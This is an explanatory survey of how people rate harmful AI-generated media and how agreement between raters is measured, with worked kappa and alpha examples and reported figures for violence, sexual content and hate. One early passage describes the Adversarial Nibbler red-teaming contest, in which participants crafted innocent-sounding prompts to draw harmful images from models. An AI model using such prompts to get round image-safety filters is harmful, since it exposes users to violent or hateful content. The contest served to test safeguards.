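# Reliability and cultural variation in human ratings of harmful generated media

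## Who rates harmful generated media, and what are the ratings used for?

Generated media are images, video or audio that an AI model produces, usually from a text prompt. Some of this material is violent, sexual or hateful. To measure and reduce it, the people who build or study the models pay other people, called raters, to look at samples and say which ones are harmful. Developers use the ratings to compare and train models and to build filters. Rating projects can be large; raters for *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) went through 57,333 generated videos.

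### From a prompt to a label

Adversarial Nibbler (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) was a public contest in which people looked for innocent-sounding prompts, such as "sleeping horse in ketchup", that lead image models to produce harmful pictures. A participant typed a prompt and got back up to twelve images from several models, in random order and without the models' names. If one of them looked harmful, the participant selected it and answered four questions: what trick the prompt relied on, how to describe the picture bluntly (for the horse prompt, "dead horse in blood"), what type of harm it showed, and which social group it targeted, if any. The prompt and the selected image then formed one item, a prompt-image pair.

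Five professional raters then judged each pair and marked the image safe, unsafe or unsure. Researchers usually combine such ratings into a single one, a step known as aggregation. When Quaye and colleagues compared their raters with automatic filters, they called an image safe if at least three of the five raters had said so, and unsafe otherwise. An image with two votes for safe, two for unsafe and one unsure therefore counted as unsafe. Other teams average numerical scores or take the most common one. If only the final label is kept, a 3–2 split looks the same as a 5–0 vote. For the contest's leaderboard, Quaye and colleagues preserved this difference by giving participants 0.2 points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

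### What the labels are for

One use of the ratings is to score a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing how often models produce harmful output. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) gave five image models harmful prompts and, for comparison, ordinary news captions. Eight people rated 1,500 of the resulting images, 250 of which were made from the news captions. On prompts for sexual content, FLUX.1-dev produced unsafe images 66% of the time and Stable Diffusion XL 32%. Someone choosing between the two models would compare these percentages, which are based entirely on the eight people's ratings.

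Rating each new model by hand is slow and expensive, so developers also use the labels to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts content into safe and unsafe. Dai and colleagues' classifier matched human judgment on 82.94% of test items. A classifier can block pictures in a product, and it can also replace human raters in scoring models. *Pulling The REINS* (2026), which tests a safety method on nine video models, measures success as the share of videos that a classifier labels safe. Some of its results use a classifier trained on the SafeSora data, so ratings collected for a 2024 dataset still affect the scores of video models in 2026.

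Software sometimes supplies the training labels instead of people. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) used software to label its training data and had 20 raters check a sample of 1,000 image-text pairs. The software matched the raters' majority vote on 81% of the images. *GuardPaint* (2026) used a vision-language model as its labeller, chosen after testing five candidates on a hand-inspected set of hard cases such as bikinis and Greek statues. *ProGuard* (2025) used the majority vote of several models.

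The remaining use is to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. Developers can then use the scores to train a generator. Dai and colleagues asked raters which of two videos made from the same prompt was safer, and their model of those choices agreed with the raters 72.41% of the time. Reward models for general appeal draw on far more data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained one on about 5 million votes between pairs of images, but the voters were asked which image they preferred, not about harm.

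Dai and colleagues use the same ratings for a benchmark, a classifier and a reward model, which saves labeling work but is risky. If the raters had consistently overlooked some kind of harm, the benchmark would not count it, the classifier would not detect it and the reward model would not discourage it. Testing any of the three against more labels from the same raters would not reveal the problem.

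### The raters

In small projects, researchers do some of the rating themselves or recruit people with similar backgrounds. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used two raters, who both had a master's degree or higher in computing or a related field and had experience judging unsafe images. Such raters understand the study well, but two people with similar technical backgrounds poorly represent the people who will eventually see the images.

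Policy raters, such as the contest's 14 professional raters, are trained to apply a written safety policy. To check that the raters were working faithfully, Quaye and colleagues included items with a known expected answer, one in every ten. The raters got 92% of the image judgments on these items right, and they spent a little over five minutes on an average item overall. Research teams sometimes train their own raters. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained five and gave them a written definition of hate for *AnimalFarm*, a study of hateful images in which cats, pigs or other non-human characters stand in for a human group.

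Crowd raters are members of the public who sign up online and give their own judgment. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 of them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to see how views of harm vary with age, gender and ethnicity. Each rater judged about 50 pairs from the Nibbler contest. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports on 637 Prolific raters and 1,000 Nibbler pairs, and describes its rating task as modelled on typical safety-rating practice.

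Real projects do not always fit these types. Dai and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers and asked them to follow their own idea of harm, but the raters were full-time staff, and a quality-control department reviewed their answers. The eight raters of Giakoumoglou and colleagues worked from detailed written guidelines, and all had a Greek cultural background. The researchers considered explicit content unambiguous enough for such a uniform group to rate. This judgment is easier to accept for gore than for hate speech, on which the raters agreed less.

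Rastogi and colleagues put the usual number of ratings at three to five per pair. Their own study, with 20 to 30, is unusual.

| Study | Raters | Ratings per item | Answer format | How the ratings become one label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chu and colleagues | 5, trained | 2, plus a third if they split | hateful or not | majority |
| *ShieldCLIP* | 20 | 3 | harmful or not | majority |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | 8, with written guidelines | at least 4 | four-point scale | average |
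| Quaye and colleagues | 14 professionals | 5 | safe, unsafe, unsure | safe if 3 or more say so |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637 crowd raters | 20–30 | five-point scale, or unsure | most common score |

### What raters are asked

Violence and sexual content appear in nearly every list of harms. Quaye and colleagues define the violent category as vivid and realistic brutality, blood or injury, and the sexual one as nudity or sexual conduct. They have a category for hate symbols, hate groups and harassment, and another for over-generalised stereotypes of social groups. Rastogi and colleagues merged those two into "bias" because they overlap in meaning and often occur together. Dai and colleagues used twelve tags, partly borrowed from film ratings, with separate tags for racial discrimination, other discrimination and hateful behaviour. *GuardPaint* has only nudity, violence and "safe", which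 covers everything else, so a racist caricature with no nudity or violence would be labelled safe.

This makes it hard to compare "hate" figures across studies. Categories also overlap within a single study. Of the images that Giakoumoglou and colleagues obtained from self-harm prompts, 34.5% counted as self-harm and 71.9% as violence.

The simplest answer format is binary, harmful or not. Many forms add an "unsure" button, and Rastogi and colleagues asked raters who pressed it to explain why, for example because they could not make sense of the picture or lacked the relevant cultural background. Graded scales capture severity. On the four-point scale of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, "mild" means that the link to the harm takes some interpretation, and "extreme" means that the picture is very likely to distress a viewer. Researchers often convert the grades back into safe and unsafe, and the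 results then depend a good deal on the cutoff. The share of images from stereotype prompts that contained a harmful stereotype was 43.6% when "mild" counted as unsafe and 32.0% when it counted as safe.

In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs and picks the safer one. This suits reward models, which need only an ordering, but it doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, since a rater shown two gruesome videos still picks one. Dai and colleagues had raters tag each video for harms first, mainly to guide the choice, but the tags also record whether a rater found a video harmful at all.

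### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent ratings of the same item give the same result. Researchers usually report it as a statistic of agreement between raters. High reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how well a rating measures what people say it measures.

One of the contest prompts asked for a picture of a Jew eating a cheeseburger, which breaks the Jewish dietary rule against mixing meat and dairy. Suppose five raters who have never heard of the rule see only someone having lunch, and all answer "safe". They agree perfectly, even though none of them noticed that the picture shows the rule being broken.

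The contest's results suggest that something like this happens in practice. Participants tagged 407 of their images as stereotypes or bias, but three or more of the five professional raters used that tag on only 3 images. For sexual imagery, the two counts were 821 and 769. Only 150 images got the stereotype tag from any professional, so at least 257 of the 407 got it from none of the five. Quaye and colleagues suspect that background and lived experience shape what people recognise as a stereotype. Participants may also have overused the tag, and neither the counts nor the professionals' unanimity can show who was right.

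Validity also depends on what raters know before they look. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the first two raters agreed on 96% of images, but they had already reviewed the original version of each scene, with human subjects in place of the animals, so they knew which stereotype to look for. The labels are good evidence that the stereotype is in the picture, but Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not measure whether people would recognise the hate unaided.

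When raters disagree, there are several possible reasons:

- Carelessness. Rastogi and colleagues mixed in plainly harmless items, such as a photo of an Irish dog, to catch people who were clicking at random.
- Ambiguous items. In the animal images, a noose or a slave market rarely split the raters, while clothing or a choice of colour often did.
- Unclear instructions. *GuardPaint* counts nudity in classical art as safe, and a rater without that rule would have to guess.
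- Real differences in values or knowledge, as with the cheeseburger.

It is difficult to tell carelessness from genuine disagreement using the ratings alone. One professional rater in the Nibbler contest did much worse than the others on the test items for prompt safety, which looks like carelessness. Quaye and colleagues read the answers, found that this rater had answered "unsure" more often, and kept the ratings, treating them as the kind of disagreement they expected.

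### How generated media differ from ordinary posts

Much of the older research on raters deals with text, memes and real social-media posts. Its findings may not apply to generated pictures, because rating them is different in several ways.

Raters often see the prompt as well as the media it produced. Dai and colleagues note that a video can look harmless alone but harmful next to its prompt. The contest presented the opposite problem, an innocent prompt beside a bloody picture. In both cases raters judge the prompt and the output together, and Rastogi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the image.

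Generated pictures may also contain errors such as extra limbs and melted faces, and raters have to decide whether these count as harm, bad drawing or neither. Crowd raters mentioned disturbing distortions in their comments, according to *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). The same paper notes that the words "Asian man" in a text are beyond dispute, but a picture meant to show an Asian man may look Japanese to one rater, Bengali to another and neither to a third. Raters who disagree about whom a picture shows will probably also disagree about whether it insults the person shown.

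Raters of generated images also have to work out intent from what is on the screen, because the images don't record real events. A moderator looking at a real photograph of a beating can ask who was hurt, who took the photo and whether the person who posted it was condemning the violence. The guidelines of Giakoumoglou and colleagues still remind raters that documenting a hate incident is different from promoting one, although their raters knew that every image was AI-generated. Real people can still be the victims, since the researchers built their prompts from news captions, some of them about named politicians.

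## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Some of this agreement would occur even if neither rater looked at the images. Two people who each toss a coin to choose between "hateful" and "not hateful" will agree on about half of them. With three labels, random answers match a third of the time, so raw figures from forms with different numbers of options are not comparable. Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. If each rater says "not hateful" to a random 95% of the images, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give both problems as reasons to correct for chance.

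### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence effect

The kappa coefficients all correct for chance with the same formula:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

The coefficients differ in how they estimate Aₑ, the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters who have both judged every item, estimates it from how often each rater uses each label. If the first rater gives label k to a share p₁ₖ of the items and the second gives it to a share p₂ₖ, then Aₑ is the sum of p₁ₖ × p₂ₖ over all the labels.

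Suppose two raters look at the same 100 images. Each calls 5 of them hateful, and they overlap on 3.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: hateful | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A: not hateful | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 3 + 93 = 96 of the 100 images, so raw agreement is 96%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

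If each rater instead calls 50 images hateful and they overlap on 48, they still differ on four images and raw agreement is 96%. But chance agreement is now 0.5, so kappa is 0.46 / 0.5 = 0.92.

This is called the prevalence effect. For the same raw agreement, kappa is lower when one label is much more common than the other. Some statisticians have proposed replacing kappa because of this effect, but Artstein and Poesio defend the low value. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of images given that label by one rater that also received it from the other. In the first example, that is 3 out of 5. Such a low proportion is a concern for anyone relying on a single rater to find the hateful images, even if the two raters agreed on many harmless ones.

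Raw agreement is also easy to inflate. If the first example also included 900 photographs of flowers that both raters called harmless, raw agreement would rise to 99.6%, but kappa would rise only from 0.58 to 0.60. Kappa still depends on the mix of images as well as on the raters. A team that picks its test images so that half are hateful will tend to get a higher kappa than a team that doesn't control the mix.

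### More raters, missing ratings and graded scales

Safety studies often collect three to five ratings per item, and not always from the same people. Fleiss' kappa handles this by counting pairs of ratings. If an item has r ratings, of which nₖ carry label k, then

agreement on the item = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / r(r − 1)

If three of five raters call an image unsafe and two call it safe, the image scores (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. A 4–1 vote scores 0.6 and a 5–0 vote scores 1. Aₒ is the average of these scores over all items. For Aₑ, Fleiss pools all the ratings, finds the share pₖ that each label received, and sums the squares pₖ². The formula doesn't depend on who gave which rating, so different people can judge different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings.

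For two raters, using Cohen's separate frequencies instead of Fleiss' pooled ones rarely makes much difference. If a strict rater calls 20 of 100 images hateful and a lenient one calls 10 of those 20 hateful, Cohen's method gives 0.615 and the pooled method gives 0.608. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the raters in the test represent a larger workforce, because the aim is to learn how well the procedure works with any raters. They also warn that many papers report a "kappa" without specifying which one.

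Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the pool, whichever items they belong to. With unordered labels, every mismatch counts as 1, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. But alpha also works when some ratings are missing, since it uses all available pairs and drops only items with a single rating.

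Krippendorff's alpha can account for the size of a disagreement. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, a rater who answers 0 is closer to one who answers 1 than to one who answers 4. In the "interval" version, scores are plain numbers and each mismatch counts as the square of the difference, so 0 against 1 counts as 1 and 0 against 4 counts as 16. In the "ordinal" version, scores are only ranks, and the distance between two scores depends on how many of the ratings fall between them.

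The choice of distance between scores can change alpha a good deal. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a small dataset in which four observers score twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. The last two values are higher because most disagreements are between neighbouring scores. An alpha for a graded harm scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the distance it used.

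| Measure | Raters | Chance estimated from | Missing ratings | Graded scales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | two | no correction | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | the same two throughout | each rater's own labels | no | only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | two or more, same number per item | all labels pooled | no | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | all labels pooled | yes | yes |

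### A real case: 96% agreement and an alpha of 0.562

The *AnimalFarm* audit of hateful images with animal characters closely resembles the first worked example. Chu and colleagues report that the first two raters agreed on 96.0% of 13,124 generated images, and that alpha was 0.562. The rare label is "not hateful", because the researchers wrote the prompts to produce hateful images and the models usually produced them.

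The published counts are enough to reproduce the figure. The two raters split on 521 images, so Dₒ is 521 / 13,124 = 0.0397. Only 4.8% of their ratings were "not hateful", so two ratings drawn at random would differ about 9.06% of the time (2 × 0.952 × 0.048). Alpha is 1 − 0.0397 / 0.0906 = 0.562. The same arithmetic gives an alpha for each of the audit's three tasks, which Chu and colleagues do not report separately:

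| Task | Both "hateful" | Both "not hateful" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image from a text prompt | 7,810 | 5 | 141 | 98.2% | 0.06 |
| Editing an existing image | 2,437 | 235 | 231 | 92.0% | 0.63 |
| Several rounds of conversation | 1,992 | 124 | 149 | 93.4% | 0.59 |
| All | 12,239 | 364 | 521 | 96.0% | 0.562 |

The task with the highest raw agreement has by far the lowest alpha. The two raters agreed on only 5 of the 146 text-prompt images that at least one of them called "not hateful". This doesn't prove that the raters were bad at the job, because nearly everything they saw was hateful and they had few chances to show they could recognise an image that wasn't. If both had called every image hateful, raw agreement would have been 100% and alpha would have been undefined, since Dₑ would be zero.

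The low alpha matters more for some uses of the labels than for others. It does little to weaken the audit's main result, that 95.9% of the generated images were hateful. The figure would be 93.3% if every image the raters disagreed on counted as harmless, and 97.2% if every one counted as hateful. The labels are much less reliable for a developer who wants to learn which animal pictures are acceptable, because when one of the two raters said "not hateful", the other agreed only 58% of the time.

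### What counts as "substantial" agreement?

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
| --- | --- |
| below 0 | poor |
| 0–0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81–1 | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing that example. They did not derive the cutoffs from evidence about how much disagreement does harm.

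Krippendorff's field, content analysis, uses a stricter convention. As Artstein and Poesio recount, he suggested in 1980 that values above 0.8 were good and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. He later described even 0.8 as a low standard. The *AnimalFarm* alpha is therefore too low for even a tentative conclusion by this convention, though it counts as "moderate" on the other scale. The labels also diverge in the worked example, where each pair of raters differs on four images in a hundred, but one pair's agreement counts as "moderate" and the other's as "almost perfect".

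The words used to describe a kappa value can affect how researchers collect their data. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, had disability experts check 2,400 generated images for harmful portrayals of blind people and people with dwarfism. On a test sample of 100 images, kappa was 0.65 for blindness and 0.97 for dwarfism. The researchers called this "substantial to near-perfect agreement" and then used one expert per image for the full dataset. That seems safe for dwarfism, but less so for blindness. About a third of the blindness images were labelled "unsafe", and at that rate a kappa of 0.65 means that two experts would disagree on roughly 15 images in 100, which can't be seen when each image has only one label.

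When a dataset's final labels are majority votes or averages, the usual coefficients understate their reliability because they compare individual ratings. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) proposes collecting two complete sets of ratings, aggregating each set in the usual way, and computing the coefficient between the two sets of aggregated labels. This doubles the cost. An older formula for averaged scores, Spearman–Brown, gives a rough estimate without a second set. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.3, an average of five should have about 0.68 and an average of 25 about 0.91. A study with many raters per item can therefore still have useful averages despite a low alpha. But the estimate for 25 raters applies only to another 25 people from the same pool, not to people from a different one.

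### Agreement between two rater pools

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, measure agreement between pools directly. The formula looks like the one for alpha, except that every pair consists of one rating from pool X and one from pool Y:

κₓ = 1 − Dₒ(X,Y) / Dₑ(X,Y)

Cross-replication reliability measures agreement between two pools of raters. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the two pools' ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by comparing their ratings across all items. It is near 0 if the two pools agree only as often as chance predicts.

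The method was tried on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos that were not generated media. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur used the same form to label the same videos, so differences in the labels between cities come from the raters.

| Emotion | Pools | Agreement inside each pool | Agreement between pools | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
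| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For contentment, raters in Kuala Lumpur had a kappa of 0.64, which is considered substantial agreement, but raters in Mexico City used the word for different faces. This is alarming because a researcher who had hired raters only in Kuala Lumpur would not have noticed the difference.

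Awe shows why the last column is necessary. Agreement between the two cities is very low, but so is agreement within each city, and two pools of raters who disagree among themselves will also disagree with each other. Wong and colleagues therefore divide κₓ by the square root of the product of the two internal reliabilities. For awe this is 0.08 / 0.12, which gives 0.69 when calculated from the unrounded values. A value near 1 means that swapping one pool for the other would make little difference to the average scores.

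Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, define the group association index as agreement within a group of raters divided by agreement between that group and everyone else. At 1, members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. Above 1, they agree more with each other, so the group has something of a shared view. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group contains a division the researchers haven't identified. The index was developed on text from chatbot conversations and social-media comments.

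Suppose every rater calls half of 100 images harmful, so two unrelated sets of answers would differ on about 50. Two members of the group differ on 30 images on average, so their reliability is 1 − 30/50 = 0.40. A member and an outsider differ on 35 on average, which gives 1 − 35/50 = 0.30. The index is 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33. Rastogi and colleagues found values from 0.83 to 1.39 across their groups of people rating generated images.

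An index of 1.33 here comes from only five extra disagreements per hundred images. The same five-image gap would give an index of 0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14 if members differed on 10 images and a member and an outsider on 15. When agreement with outsiders is close to zero, as for contentment, the ratio becomes meaningless. The index therefore needs to be read together with the two reliabilities used to calculate it. It also doesn't distinguish between a group that scores above 1 because it sees more harm than others do, because it sees less, or because it sees harm in different images.

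Small groups can have a high index by chance. Ordinary significance tests assume independent data points, but ratings are not independent because each rater judges many items. Prabhakaran and colleagues instead shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times, keeping each rater's answers intact, and recompute the index each time. If the shuffled groups rarely reach the observed value, that value is probably not due to chance. Since a study may test dozens of groups, some will pass by chance, so they also report which results remain significant after a correction for multiple tests.

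### What no coefficient can show

The disagreement over four images in the first worked example could have different causes. Each rater may have pressed the wrong button twice. Or all four images may be caricatures that draw on old propaganda, and each rater may have known the source of only two. Either explanation would produce the same table and the same kappa of 0.58.

To tell mistakes from real differences of opinion, researchers need more than one round of labels. They can show the same raters the same images again some weeks later and check whether their answers stay consistent, which is called intra-rater reliability. Raters will probably repeat a considered opinion but not a slip of the finger. This test can still miss some mistakes, because a rater who misunderstood the instructions may give the same wrong answer twice. Comparing groups of raters helps only when the difference of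 opinion follows a trait that the researchers recorded.

Whether disagreements are random or follow a pattern also matters when the labels are used to train a model. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned successfully from very noisy labels, as long as the disagreements were random. Labels with high agreement could still cause problems if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern, because a model can learn that pattern.

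A coefficient also can't show that the agreed label is right, since raters who all miss the point of the cheeseburger picture still agree perfectly. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters redo a random part of the dataset. They suggest looking for collusion, or for instructions that oversimplify the task, if the crowd raters agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do. That check depends on choosing the right people to trust, and for hateful images that choice is open to dispute.

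## How much do raters agree about violent, sexual and hateful content?

Published agreement figures for harmful generated media range from about 0.24 to 0.93. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest, from three trained safety experts who judged 32,592 generated videos with sound. All three gave the same answer on 96.26% of the videos, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933. The lowest comes from Rastogi and colleagues, whose 637 crowd raters had an overall reliability of 0.24 on items chosen because they were contested. The two studies used different raters, items and questions, so the gap has no single explanation.

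The other figures for generated media lie in between. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), an older dataset of real and generated images, three of the researchers rated all the images themselves so that nobody else would have to see them. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), Peng, Xu and colleagues tested models that can both interpret and produce images. Three raters with backgrounds in AI safety gave each output a "contextual" judgment, which takes the user's intent into account, and an "intrinsic" judgment, which concerns the output alone.

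| Study | Medium | Raters | Items | Answer format | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | video with sound | 3 trained safety experts | 32,592 | intended harm present or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.93 |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | images | 8, with written guidelines | 1,500 | four-point scale for each harm | Fleiss' kappa 0.61 (hate) to 0.85 (gore, sexual content) |
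| Peng and colleagues, contextual | text and images | 3 with AI safety backgrounds | 2,939 | safe, unsafe or refusal | mean pairwise Cohen's kappa 0.85 |
| Peng and colleagues, intrinsic | text and images | the same 3 | 2,939 | safe or unsafe | mean pairwise Cohen's kappa 0.74 |
| Peng and colleagues, intrinsic | edited images only | the same 3 | 229 | safe or unsafe | mean pairwise Cohen's kappa 0.63 |
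| *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* | images | 2 with technical degrees | 400 | safe or unsafe | Cohen's kappa 0.79 |
| *UnsafeBench* | images | 3 of the researchers | 7,117 | safe, unsafe or not applicable | Fleiss' kappa 0.46 |

The two overall figures from Peng and colleagues mostly describe text, because only 619 of the 2,939 outputs were generated or edited images. The figure for edited images is lower because raters judged them without the request. If a user asks a model to make someone look injured and the model adds a faint mark, a rater who hasn't seen the request may not notice anything.

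Raters also disagree about things unrelated to harm. The two raters in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reached a kappa of 0.72 on whether an image was garbled, slightly below their 0.79 on whether it was safe. The raters in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study reached only 0.46 on how realistic an image looked, lower than their agreement on hate.

### Is hate harder to agree on than sex or gore?

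The best evidence comes from Giakoumoglou and colleagues, because one group of people rated one set of generated images for five kinds of harm on the same scale. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was about 0.85 for both gore and sexual content and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate.

Before blaming the type of harm, it is worth ruling out two other causes. Kappa tends to fall when a label is rare, and raters tend to disagree more when the harm is faint. The published label counts allow a rough check on both:

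| Harm | Fleiss' kappa | Share of all images showing it | Share of those that were only "mild" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violence or gore | 0.85 | 34% | 16% |
| Sexual content | 0.85 | 12% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 6% | 35% |
| Stereotypes | 0.62 | 12% | 38% |
| Hate | 0.61 | 16% | 57% |

Rarity doesn't explain the gap. Raters agreed well about self-harm even though it appeared in only 6% of the images, and hate was more common than sexual content. Raters may have agreed less about hate partly because more than half of the hateful images were graded only mildly hateful. However, each final grade is an average, so an image that half the raters call harmless and half call moderate ends up as "mild". Some of the "mild" grades may therefore reflect disagreement.

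Stereotypes were as common as sexual content and not much more likely to be mild, yet their kappa was 0.22 lower. This suggests that the type of harm does affect how much raters agree.

Raters disagreed about whether a picture of a rally with UK flags was hateful. The flags alone don't make it hateful, so raters had to infer whether the rest of the scene implied hostility towards some group, which they don't have to do when judging a picture of a severed limb.

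*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) also found the least agreement on hate, but its in-house raters agreed little more on violence. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

Research on real memes gives some reason to doubt that hate is always harder to agree on. For *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), five trained experts independently labelled 1,000 memes. Fleiss' kappa was nearly the same for discrimination (0.80), violence (0.82) and vulgar content (0.81). In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of Arabic memes, Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for whether a meme was hateful. Under its labelling rule, a rude or insulting meme counted as hateful only if it targeted a protected category of people.

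Such a rule makes it easier for raters to agree with each other, but another team may use a different rule. *From Recognition to Reasoning* relabelled memes from five existing datasets under one set of definitions, which changed between 2% and 37% of the labels, depending on the dataset. A label can therefore be very reliable within one project and still differ in another.

Without that kind of training, agreement about hateful memes can be much lower. *Multi3Hate* (2024) collected judgments from respondents in five countries, and Krippendorff's alpha within each country ranged from 0.39 to 0.47.

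For generated images, hate and stereotypes seem harder to agree on than sexual content, even when raters have detailed written guidelines. For memes, trained teams have closed this gap. One possible reason is that a meme usually has a caption, which may name the target of the joke, while viewers of a generated image often have to work out whether there is a target and who it is.

### Do small expert teams agree more than the public?

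Small teams with training or guidelines produced all the kappas above 0.8 for generated media. But small teams of like-minded experts can still disagree often. The three raters of *UnsafeBench* were colleagues working from the same written policy, and their kappa was only 0.46 on generated images and 0.49 on real ones. Judging by how common each final label was, two raters gave the same answer on roughly two-thirds of the images.

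The raters' task was difficult. The policy covered eleven categories, including spam, deception and political content, and raters could also answer "not applicable" if an image was too blurry or garbled to judge. About 29% of the generated images ended up with that label, compared with 13% of the real ones, so some of the disagreement was probably about whether a picture showed anything recognisable.

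Agreement can also vary a lot within one field of expertise. In the study by Xu and colleagues, disability experts agreed with each other far more about dwarfism than about blindness.

Whether raters have worked out a common standard seems to matter more than their background. The clearest example is *MOMENTA* (2021), a study of two collections of harmful memes. After a first round of rating, the average kappa was 0.24 on one collection and 0.27 on the other. The raters then discussed their disagreements and rated the memes again, and kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.71. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since they had just discussed those memes. But kappa was still 0.68 on both collections in the main round of rating, so most of the improvement lasted.

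The raters were the same people before and after, with the same education and politics. If the study had reported only its final figures, a reader might have attributed them to expertise. Discussion can raise kappa by clearing up a misunderstanding of the rules, but also by leading people to adopt the view of whoever argues most confidently.

Some projects call in experts only when other raters disagree. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), an early benchmark, had three people review each meme, and experts decided the cases where crowd raters were seriously split. A different set of raters labelled the test memes and matched the official answers 84.7% of the time. That would be a kappa of about 0.69 if half of the memes were hateful.

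The researchers gave ten batches of these memes to separate raters, and accuracy was between 83% and 87% in every batch. This consistency suggests that most mismatches came from difficult memes or questionable official labels rather than a few careless raters.

Kappa and alpha compare ratings in pairs, so adding similar raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. The five experts in *From Recognition to Reasoning* agreed far more than the three in *UnsafeBench*. Pools of hundreds usually have lower agreement because their members are more varied and less trained, and because researchers tend to recruit large pools when they want to study disagreement.

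Differences in answer format complicate all of these comparisons. In *D-HUMOR* (2025), another study of real memes, Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 for whether a meme was dark humour and 0.59 for how intense it was. Fleiss' kappa counts neighbouring grades as a complete mismatch, so agreement will usually look worse on a graded scale than on a yes-or-no question. In *AHA-Memes*, kappa was likewise lower for the type of hate a meme contained (0.75) than for whether it was hateful (0.91).

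| Study of real memes | Raters | Question | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AHA-Memes* | three pairs | hateful or not | Cohen's kappa 0.91 |
| *From Recognition to Reasoning* | 5 trained experts | five categories of harm | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 |
| *D-HUMOR* | trained raters | dark humour or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.70 |
| *MOMENTA* | 3 per meme, after discussion | how harmful | Cohen's kappa 0.68 |
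| *MOMENTA* | the same, before discussion | how harmful | Cohen's kappa 0.24 and 0.27 |
| *Multi3Hate* | respondents in five countries | hate speech or not | Krippendorff's alpha 0.39 to 0.47 |

### Clear cases and borderline ones

The choice of items can change agreement as much as the choice of raters. Suppose two raters agree on 98% of clear images and 60% of borderline ones, and each calls half of the images harmful. For the same two raters, kappa is 0.88 if one image in ten is borderline, 0.58 if half are, and 0.20 if all are.

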